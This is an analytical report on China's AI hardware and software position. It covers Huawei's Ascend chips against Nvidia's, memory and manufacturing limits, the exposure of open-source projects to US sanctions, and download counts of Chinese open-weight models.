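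Washington's policy reversals have weakened both strategies. It restricted H20 sales in April 2025 and licensed them in July, then opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026 and restricted rented computing that November. Chinese companies had time to obtain chips when the rules were loose, and each new restriction strengthened Beijing's argument that they should not rely on American suppliers.

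## Huawei and the replacement of imported chips

China's government could discourage purchases of American chips because Chinese companies could buy domestic ones instead. Huawei, the largest domestic supplier, designs the Ascend AI processors, and smaller companies sell their own. Chinese chips passed half of the domestic market in 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). But a Chinese chip usually has much less computing power than a leading American one, and some of its most important parts may be foreign.

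### Why Nvidia's share can be 34 percent, 8 percent or zero

Suppliers shipped 2.008 million AI chips, or accelerators, to the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, or 34 percent, which was 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 percent, up from a little over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

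Other reports put Nvidia's share far lower, mostly because they measure something else. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang saying that Nvidia had "dropped to zero" in China. No licensed H200 had shipped at that point, so he was fairly describing Nvidia's own data center chip sales there. The 8 percent figure is a forecast by analysts at Bernstein, who thought Nvidia's share could fall to about that level in the coming years, from 66 percent in 2024.

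A third firm, TrendForce, expects Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers to have a combined 21 percent of the AI server market in 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). It expects Chinese chip companies to have 56 percent, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to make up the other 23 percent.

IDC's count is still hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's H200 revenue from China in the quarter to July was below $0.9 billion. Spread over 678,000 chips, that is at most about $1,300 each, and no data center accelerator is that cheap. Some of the chips may have been old stock or weaker products, and others may have arrived through third countries, legally or not. IDC did not say which products it counted, or whether they included the restricted B200 and B300, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%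 出货量同比降44%* (凤凰网, 2026).

The missing product list matters because Nvidia's chips differ widely in processing power. If all 678,000 were H20s, they would equal only about 100,000 H100s in rated processing power, and if they were all B300s, about 1.7 million. Huawei's 572,000 chips equal roughly 340,000 H100s at the average rating used below. Huawei may therefore have supplied anywhere from a fifth to three times as much processing power as Nvidia in those six months.

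### From chip counts to processing power

Epoch AI has made this conversion for everything the two companies will produce in 2026, wherever they sell it.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power, so its total output of computing power is a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's. This figure compares production, not market share in China, where Nvidia sells very little of what it makes.

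Both totals are estimates, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's share rises only to 6 percent. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. Based on IDC's figure for the first half, Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 in the second half to reach that total. This is possible because it planned its main shipments of a new chip for those months.

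The conversion counts only rated speed, and it uses 16-bit operations for the Ascend 910C because that chip lacks the usual 8-bit format. Huawei's chips probably perform below their rated speed because their software is weaker, but their memory makes them more useful for some work.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That does not fit a starting point of 4 percent of Nvidia's production, but it roughly fits Epoch AI's finding that the chips Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone would equal about one two-hundredth of Nvidia's output in 2026.

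### Foreign parts in a Chinese chip

Most of the gap between those two estimates comes from foreign parts and substitutes for HBM. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, is the clearest example of foreign dependence. Huawei designed the chip, but engineers who took it apart found that both of its core components were foreign. The processor dies, each a single piece of silicon, came from TSMC in Taiwan, and the HBM came from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

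Epoch AI reports that, despite US controls, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the American restrictions of December 2024. Many of the 910C's processor dies reportedly came from TSMC, though one teardown is not enough to determine the foreign share of every 910C.

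The table shows where Epoch AI thinks Huawei gets the memory for its 2026 chips. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by their rating in H100-equivalents, about 0.76 for a 910C and 0.51 for a 950.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
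| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

On these figures, only 16 percent of Huawei's chips use Chinese HBM. About a third use foreign HBM, and those chips provide more than 40 percent of the processing power. The smuggling estimate is the weakest of the figures. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls it highly speculative.

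### Why memory is the first limit

Each AI chip needs a set amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a shortage of it caps the number of chips Huawei can finish, however many processor dies it has. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, put only about 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Turning a wafer into a finished AI chip takes around five months. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, before the new supply is large enough to replace it.

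Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around this shortage. A model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt, which is mostly calculation. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Decode depends heavily on memory speed because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. The 950PR handles prefill with slower, more plentiful memory, and Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode and training.

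Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in early 2027 and will have 288 gigabytes of memory and 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950DT, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). In December 2026, Huawei asked prospective buyers to find their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for it, according to Peddie's *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (2026). Huawei's researchers plan to present a custom memory design in February. Its interface is twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard generation, which could give each stack more bandwidth if the design works. However, a conference paper does not show that anyone can manufacture the design in volume.

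The gap in processing power between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM depends on how much memory each has and how much processing power each gets from a gigabyte of it. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much processing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much HBM but to get 9 times as much processing power from each gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times. More Chinese memory would therefore halve the gap, and Huawei's weaker chips would then account for nearly as much of it as the memory shortage.

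### Why chip performance is the next limit

SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's newer processors, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine circuits in several passes with older equipment. This costs more and spoils more chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. JP Morgan estimates that a Huawei Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer to finished package, while comparable TSMC production takes about three.

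Huawei still plans to double performance in each of the next two generations.

| Chip | Timing | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 14.4 |

Two doublings would make the 970 four times as powerful as the 950. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20 percent, so the remaining factor of roughly 3.3 (4 ÷ 1.2) has to come mostly from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and a failed package wastes everything inside it. For the 950, Huawei shrank its two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters each, probably so that more of them would work. The smaller dies are why the 950 has a lower rating than the older 910C.

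Even if Huawei keeps to this schedule, the 970 will be its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages and can fill them with denser silicon.

Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits on top of each other to fit more transistors into the same area. It began with a phone chip in 2026 and does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. The delay makes sense because defects hit large chips much harder. Suppose 70 percent of phone dies work, at 137 square millimeters each. At the same density of defects, the share of working dies at 800 square millimeters would be:

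0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12, or 12 percent

A two-layer stack works only if both dies work. If Huawei bonded untested dies, about half of the phone stacks would work (0.70 × 0.70), but only 1 or 2 percent of the large ones. It could avoid much of this loss by bonding only dies that pass testing, though the bonding itself can fail, and stacked processors are hard to cool. Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips in 2028, on a much denser process.

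### Software that works after repairs

CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, has had far fewer users than CUDA, and they have found and fixed far fewer of its faults. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports that running two versions of a DeepSeek model on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips took twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's adapter for vLLM, a common program for serving models. One fault corrupted the model's output without stopping the program. Others crashed the service under heavy load, and Yu had to turn off several features that would have made it faster.

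Both models eventually ran correctly, and one matched or beat its reference scores on two image-and-text tests. The study covers a single server with older chips and unusually demanding models, so a more ordinary model on a 950 might need less work.

*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an easier case, an image and language model that its developers trained and ran entirely on Ascend chips. One added line of code redirected most CUDA calls to Huawei's software. The team still had to rebuild some components, including the one that divides work among the model's specialized parts, because the originals relied on software for Nvidia-style processors.

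China's government recognizes the problem. In May 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that domestic hardware and software should go from "usable" to "easy to use," according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). The 950 also supports the programming model that CUDA is built on, so moving CUDA code to the chip should be easier.

Export controls may speed up the replacement of imported chips by pushing users from American suppliers to Huawei. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips use Huawei's instead and help it find bugs. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that Huawei's engineers could prepare their software, but did not give Nvidia or AMD the same access. However, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to still prefer Western chips for training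 when they can get them, because Chinese software is unstable and poorly documented.

### Serving models and training them

Huawei's Ascend chips trail Nvidia's by more in training than in inference, which means running a finished model. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one Nvidia GB300 can replace three to five Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in frontier training. Inference depends more on memory speed, where Nvidia's lead is only about two to one. Training needs more calculation, and thousands of chips must keep exchanging updates, so one slow or broken machine can hold up the rest.

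DeepSeek's record fits this division. It tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. V4, released in April 2026, runs on Ascend chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek also used them for part of the training, but neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said that the chips were used for pre-training, the long first stage that takes the most computing power.

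In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to roughly 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham considers that a fair ratio for inference and calculates that the Huawei chips could handle DeepSeek's current traffic. DeepSeek reportedly plans to add at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, also for inference, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the plan depends on Huawei's production.

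The best evidence that domestic chips can train large models comes from Meituan, a food delivery company. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that the company trained entirely on specialized AI chips, without having to return to an earlier saved version. The card does not name the chips, but TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports that Meituan used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators and no Nvidia hardware for pre-training.

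Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible. The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. A standard approximation gives the amount of calculation:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Training Meituan's model on 50,000 older Ascend 910Bs would take about 33 days, assuming the chips ran at 30 percent of their rated speed and allowing for breakdowns. Meituan has not published the actual training time or efficiency. The model is some way behind the leading ones, although that may have as much to do with Meituan as with the chips.

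Cunningham infers that Meituan trained LongCat on Huawei's 910B because Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800. If that is right, the training run may have used foreign parts, because Epoch AI assigns some of the stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to about 300,000 910Bs. LongCat is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company can train a very large model without Nvidia chips, but weaker evidence that it can do so without South Korean memory.

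### The Horinger data center

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of how much computing power China can put in one place. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs. They used the count to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, then how much power the servers could use, and then how many chips that power would run. They assumed each building held a type of chip that Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened.

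An estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were running at Horinger by November 2026. Together they have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Another site in Horinger's region, which ByteDance may be using, has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

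Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after a building for 950-series chips opens. Land and electricity do not seem to be limiting its growth. Nearly all of its current chips are 910Cs, so one of China's largest "domestic" AI data centers probably runs largely on TSMC processors and Korean memory.

### The case for faster catch-up

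The most striking evidence that Huawei is closer than these estimates suggest is a claim by MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer. MiniMax says its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens a second on each 950DT, as many as rival models produce on a GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). M4 gets around the shortage of HBM by moving some of its working data to ordinary solid-state drives.

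The comparison is between different models as well as different chips, so part of the gain comes from M4's design. A fair test would also run M4 on the GB300. Cunningham estimates that the GB300 is about three times as fast as the 950DT on the same workload. But a model that suits the available chip may be good enough for a company that only wants to serve users cheaply, and Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300.

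Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that people should judge Huawei by its whole systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 chips with optical connections, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current rack, and a newer Huawei system is meant to link 8,192. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive at the system level. But CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, and chips at opposite ends of the 8,192-chip system have to share connections that may become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to show how well it works.

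Huawei could also catch up by making more chips. It nearly doubled production in 2026, and SMIC aims to increase its advanced capacity fivefold in two years. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Huawei can make China less dependent on imported chips without matching Nvidia, because a cut-off does less harm once domestic chips can do the work at a tolerable price. Domestic chips are already close to that point for inference. For frontier training, Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Huawei 950DTs could complete the final run of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with about five days for the same number of Nvidia GB300s. The experiments before such a run can take several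 times as much computing power as the run itself, so a developer would need the Huawei chips for many months.

Huawei has also begun offering the new chips abroad. It scheduled its Ascend 950 cloud service to go on sale in China on September 30, 2026, and in other countries on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first 950DT cluster, a $150 million project in southern China, opened to foreign customers in November, ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports. While supply is this short, serving foreign customers leaves fewer chips for Chinese developers.

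## Open-source software governed from abroad

A Chinese developer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's often keeps working in PyTorch, an American framework for building and training AI models. PyTorch is open source, so its license lets anyone copy, use and change the code without asking permission. The same is true of Linux, the operating system on most servers, and of Kubernetes, which Google created to run large applications across many machines.

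Users of open-source software need more than a copy of the code. They also need people to fix bugs, warn of security holes, and decide which changes enter the official version, known as upstream. A project also needs a place to host the work and often a foundation to hold its money and trademarks. PyTorch, Linux and Kubernetes all belong to the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit. Their developers work largely in the open, and many projects use GitHub, a hosting service that Microsoft owns. American law applies to these organizations, but it can do little about copies of the code held in China.

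### Why the choice of blacklist matters

American export controls mostly do not cover open-source software. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as it stood in August 2026, excludes software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, with special conditions for encryption. A week after Huawei's Entity List designation in May 2019, the Linux Foundation (2019) told its communities that the listing should not affect them. Huawei could still contribute code, attend meetings and pay membership fees. It could also stay on the private lists that some projects use to warn major users of a security hole before publishing the fix.

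The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a separate sanctions list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), with whom Americans generally may not do business. Companies on the Entity List are not automatically on the SDN list. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) explains that OFAC's restrictions often apply even when the code is public.

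The foundation distinguishes between receiving information and providing a service. An American maintainer can probably accept an unsolicited patch from an SDN's employee, because existing code counts as information. Discussing improvements to the patch could count as a service. Projects should also be wary of accepting drivers that make an SDN's processor work with the project's software. This is the foundation's reading of the law, as OFAC has not issued clear guidance on open source.

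If the Treasury added Huawei to the SDN list, American maintainers would probably have to stop working with its engineers and refuse code written to support its Ascend chips, even if the export rule for published software stayed the same. Huawei could keep that code in its own version of PyTorch, but would have to update it after every upstream change.

### What sanctioned developers lost

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, removed several Russian developers from the official list of maintainers. *Russian Linux kernel maintainers blocked* (Saran, 2024) reports that they could return if they provided "sufficient documentation." Bottomley (2024), another kernel developer, explained in an email to one of them that the problem was working for a company on the OFAC sanctions list. Much of Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States, so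 the project could not ignore American law. Bottomley hoped the project would not also have to delete the Russians' existing patches.

GitHub had faced a similar problem in July 2019, when it restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea, as Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019) reported. GitHub explained in *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) that these users had lost access to private repositories, which only chosen people can see, but could still use public ones. It later obtained an OFAC license to restore full service in Iran. Its current policy excludes North Korea altogether, and GitHub believes the law prevents some restricted users from downloading their own private code.

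These cases give a rough guide to what full sanctions would do to a Chinese company or its developers.

| What they use | Likely effect of full sanctions |
|---|---|
| Copies they already hold | They keep them |
| New public releases | Usually still available, unless the host blocks them |
| Private repositories and paid accounts | Cut off, perhaps with the code inside |
| Posts as maintainers | Lost |
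| Joint work on patches | Barred or legally risky |
| Upstream support for the company's hardware | Probably refused |

Hosts can also be stricter than GitHub. GitLab's *Trade Compliance* bars users from transferring its software to any company on the Entity List unless they have US authorization.

In 2021 a Chinese government technology official, Wang Xiaodong, warned that sanctions could cut access to upstream updates overnight. The Russian and Iranian cases suggest that developers would still get public updates but have less say in them. These precedents are imperfect because neither country matters as much to these projects as China does.

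### Replacements, backups and domestic layers

The research firm China Policy identifies four Chinese responses: replacing foreign tools, building backups for them, surrounding them with domestic products, and joining foreign projects to gain influence. Its figures for 2025 and 2026 show how far China has replaced foreign tools.

| Chinese tool | Use | Foreign counterpart | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
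| openEuler | 57.3 percent of new server operating systems in China | Other server systems | The remaining 42.7 percent, including any Chinese rivals |
| PaddlePaddle and MindSpore | About 11 percent of Chinese developers each | PyTorch and TensorFlow | About 64 percent combined |
| Tools and services built around Kubernetes | No figure | Kubernetes | About 70 percent of the Chinese market |
| Gitee | About 14 million users | GitHub | About 150 million users worldwide |

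Huawei released openEuler as open source at the end of 2019, and its share of new installations rose from 50.2 percent in 2024 to 57.3 percent in 2025. But openEuler is a version of Linux, so it still draws on foreign upstream work even though it replaces a foreign supplier.

HarmonyOS, Huawei's phone system, has gone further. The 2019 restrictions cut Huawei off from Google's Android ecosystem even though Android's basic code was open. Huawei was already developing an alternative, and in October 2024 it released a version with no Android code and its own kernel in place of Linux, according to Interconnected, a newsletter by someone who once led GitHub's international expansion. China Policy ranks HarmonyOS as the world's third-largest mobile operating system.

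Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore do much the same job as PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, but remain backups. Nobody has forced Chinese developers off PyTorch, and a framework is more useful when other people's code already works with it. The hub attachment model predicts this pattern. Huawei replaced Android after Google's services became unavailable, while most AI developers have kept the American frameworks they can still use.

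Chinese companies sell tools and support built around Kubernetes and have not tried to replace it. If they were cut off from the project, they could keep running their current version, but it would become less secure unless they fixed newly discovered flaws themselves. They probably have the engineers to do so, since large Chinese companies are among the project's biggest contributors.

Comparing Gitee with GitHub is unfair to Gitee because GitHub's users come from all over the world, but Gitee has not become the main workplace even for Chinese projects. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) chose it as the preferred domestic host in 2020, and notable projects made copies there, but Interconnected finds that most of the work stayed on GitHub.

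### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

The fourth response, joining to gain influence, is clearest in RISC-V. RISC-V, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, is an instruction set, the basic commands that software uses to control a processor. Chip designers usually license an instruction set from Arm or Intel, but anyone can use RISC-V without paying. A company that adopts it still has to design a processor and find a factory to make it, so RISC-V does not ease China's shortage of advanced manufacturing.

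RISC-V has become more important for AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued after the 2023 chip controls that RISC-V did not yet threaten those controls, because AI chips typically use their makers' own instruction sets. In RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026), chief architect Krste Asanović reports that almost every new AI accelerator project he has seen uses RISC-V. Asanović has an interest in the technology's success, since he helped create it and founded a company that sells it, but Nvidia's use of RISC-V is also good evidence. In 2024 Nvidia shipped a billion RISC-V cores, which handle jobs such as power management inside its chips.

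The foundation that manages RISC-V moved from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020. Its chief executive at the time, Calista Redmond, had told Reuters that members were "concerned about possible geopolitical disruption." The organization's public explanations are more guarded. RISC-V International acknowledges on one page that Swiss incorporation calms such concerns, but denies on another that any one country, company, government or event prompted the move.

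CSET argues that the United States now has no clear way to stop the organization from publishing standards or admitting Chinese companies, and could only restrict the Americans who take part. But RISC-V still relies on American organizations after the move. The Linux Foundation provides services such as accounting and legal support, and RISC-V's engineers write the specifications on GitHub.

### Chinese seats and American proposals

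Six of the 22 directors listed by RISC-V International represent organizations in mainland China. One of the six is from Huawei and another is from the processor designer Phytium, both of which are on the Entity List. At least eight directors come from American companies, including the chair, who is from Qualcomm. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Warner (2025) put the Chinese share at "nearly half." Directors serve two-year terms, so the board may have changed between the two counts, or Warner may have counted differently.

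Seats are also a weak measure of influence, because some come with membership. Chengwei Capital received places on both the board and the technical steering committee when it joined at the top level in 2021, according to RISC-V International's *Investment firm Chengwei Capital to join the RISC-V Board of Directors* (2021). RISC-V International's *2026-05-06 TSC Meeting* (2026) records that three members of that committee were going on probation for not voting enough. Two were Chinese (the chip company Sanechips and the Institute of Computing Technology) and one was American (Synopsys).

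Engineering work is better evidence of Chinese influence. An executive at China's Stream Computing is vice chair of RISC-V's AI group. The RISE Project (2026), which develops RISC-V software under the Linux Foundation, lists a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher alongside a Google engineer for its AI work. The academy has also open-sourced Xiangshan, a high-performance processor design, and Xinhua Silk Road (2026) reports that several companies have built chips based on it.

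American lawmakers worry that this cooperation helps China get around export controls. In November 2023, members of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) asked the Commerce Department to require licenses for Americans who work with China on RISC-V. They cited a report that China accounted for half of the RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. That figure is weak evidence of technical leadership because it counts simple controllers and powerful processors equally.

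Warner's proposal targeted projects that give governance roles to companies on the Entity List. He asked the department to consider its "deemed export" authority, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export. He also named the PyTorch Foundation among the bodies that had admitted leading Chinese companies, so the proposal could apply well beyond chip design.

Both proposals have to deal with the exemption for published technology, which covers open specifications and hardware designs as well as software. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* describes removing the exemption as a major shift in policy. The government could try to control unpublished advice instead, but such rules can drive American engineers out of standards work, as happened after Huawei was listed.

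CSET expects that if Washington restricts American participation in RISC-V, development will continue without Americans and China will have more influence. This seems right for the specification, which is already public, but is less certain for high-end processor design, where American engineers may have knowledge that isn't in any specification.

### A Chinese foundation with a ministry behind it

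China has also built its own version of the Linux Foundation, the OpenAtom Foundation, which began in June 2020 with MIIT's backing. Its founders included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. It hosts OpenHarmony, the open-source base of HarmonyOS, and supports openEuler.

Banks and government offices may hesitate to adopt software that Huawei alone controls, and Huawei's rivals may hesitate to improve it. Putting the software under a foundation like OpenAtom makes it shared infrastructure, at least formally. OpenAtom also sits on national standards committees, which helps its projects qualify for purchase by state-owned companies. Xie Shaofeng, its chair since March 2026, spent two decades at MIIT.

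The Chinese state came late to open source. Interconnected notes that the *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, did not mention open source, while MIIT's 2021 software plan mentioned it 27 times. By then Chinese companies had been using and writing open-source code for years, mainly to save money and grow.

State support now comes with supervision. Under recent enforcement campaigns, the government can penalize hosting sites that fail to verify users' identities or to remove problematic models and datasets promptly. China Policy expects compliance to burden small companies and individual developers most. Foreign volunteers would have even less reason to comply. The Warsaw research center OSW argues more broadly in *Open code, closed system* that open source thrives on criticism and freedom of action, which conflict with the Communist Party's desire for control.

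In March 2019, a Chinese programmer started a GitHub repository to protest the tech industry's 72-hour work weeks. It gathered more than 200,000 endorsements within weeks. Browsers run by Tencent and Alibaba blocked the campaign's website, but the repository stayed up. Beijing briefly blocked GitHub itself in 2013 and could do so again, but Chinese developers objected loudly to that block because they needed the site for work. Their access depends on both the Chinese and US governments, and each has reasons to leave it open.

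### Who contributes to AI projects

The best available count of contributions comes from Kaiyuanshe, a Chinese open-source association, and Ant Group. *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era*, by Chen and Jiang, describes a survey of 114 prominent projects related to large language models. Developers in the United States made 37.4 percent of the contributions, those in China 18.7 percent and those in Germany 6.5 percent.

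China's share is large enough to show that it does more than use other people's code, but the count is incomplete. More than 360,000 GitHub accounts had contributed, and the percentages cover only the 124,351 developers with a known location. If Chinese developers are less likely to state where they live, their true share is higher. The count records location, not nationality or employer, so a Chinese citizen at Google in California counts toward the American total. It excludes work done only on Gitee or inside companies.

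It also doesn't show who decides what enters the code. Maintainers make that choice, but anyone who reports a bug counts as a contributor. Chen and Jiang also attribute more than 60 percent of contributions to AI infrastructure to Chinese developers, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure and may be the combined Chinese and American share. Downloads of Chinese AI models, which the next section covers, are a separate measure.

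### Integrated and still dependent

China's AI sector is integrated into the American-centered open-source network and depends on it. Chinese companies belong to the main foundations and gain influence by contributing code. Huawei became the largest contributor to a Linux release in December 2022, more than three years after its blacklisting. Chinese companies have replaced some products, but most of their AI developers still use American frameworks.

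China's dependence on open-source software governed from abroad is much less dangerous than its dependence on foreign chips and memory. A factory cannot make AI processors without high-bandwidth memory, but developers who lost access to PyTorch's maintainers could keep using PyTorch without interruption. Problems would come later, as Chinese engineers took over maintenance and their version diverged from the original. American projects would also lose Chinese contributors, which gives the US government a reason for restraint that it does not have when it blocks a chip sale.

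## Chinese open-weight models and distillation

Chinese developers contribute about half as much as American ones to the open-source software behind AI, but they have become the leading suppliers of open-weight models. As recently as 2024, developers who wanted a model to download and modify usually chose Llama, from America's Meta, or a model from France's Mistral. The best-known Chinese alternatives are Alibaba's Qwen, which comes in many sizes, DeepSeek's large V and R models, and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Developers mostly get them from Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main website for sharing models, so China has gained this influence inside a US-led network. Chinese companies have also learned from closed American models, in ways that US agencies call malicious.

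### Three counts of downloads

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. They counted requests for a model's files as downloads and assigned each model to the country where its developer is headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones at the end of July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. More than 90% of the Chinese downloads came in the final year. Lambert campaigns for more investment in American open models, so he has some interest in finding a Chinese lead, but two other counts also show one.

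Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found a much narrower lead. Hugging Face (2026) attributes 41 percent of downloads over the past year to China but barely describes its method.

| Count | Models covered | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
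| Longpre and colleagues | 851,000 models of all types | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Not specified | "Past year," as of March 2026 | 41% | Not given |

Longpre and colleagues report lower shares mainly because they included more kinds of developers. Almost 58 percent of the downloads they counted were of models from unaffiliated individuals and online groups, which they did not assign to any country. Some of these groups repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, so downloads of a repackaged Qwen model are credited to the group rather than to China. Of the downloads credited to either China or the United States, China had 52 percent in Longpre and colleagues' count and 61 percent in Lambert and Brand's.

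The two teams also counted differently. Longpre and colleagues counted each user at most once a day, to remove automated downloads, and left out models more than a year old. In their count, DeepSeek had 9.6 percent of recent downloads and Qwen had 4.6 percent. In Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, while DeepSeek had 128 million that January. Lambert and Brand's later period explains some of the difference, but Qwen's lead in their count comes mainly from its small models, which automated programs download repeatedly.

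The Chinese lead in downloads that Lambert and Brand report comes mostly from Alibaba. All other Chinese developers together had about 210 million downloads, less than a third of the American total.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts as one download, while a test program that fetches the same model every night may count every time. Copies from a cloud provider or from ModelScope, Alibaba's sharing site, do not count. Open models also have a smaller share of the market than closed models, which have 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue according to an estimate cited by Longpre and colleagues.

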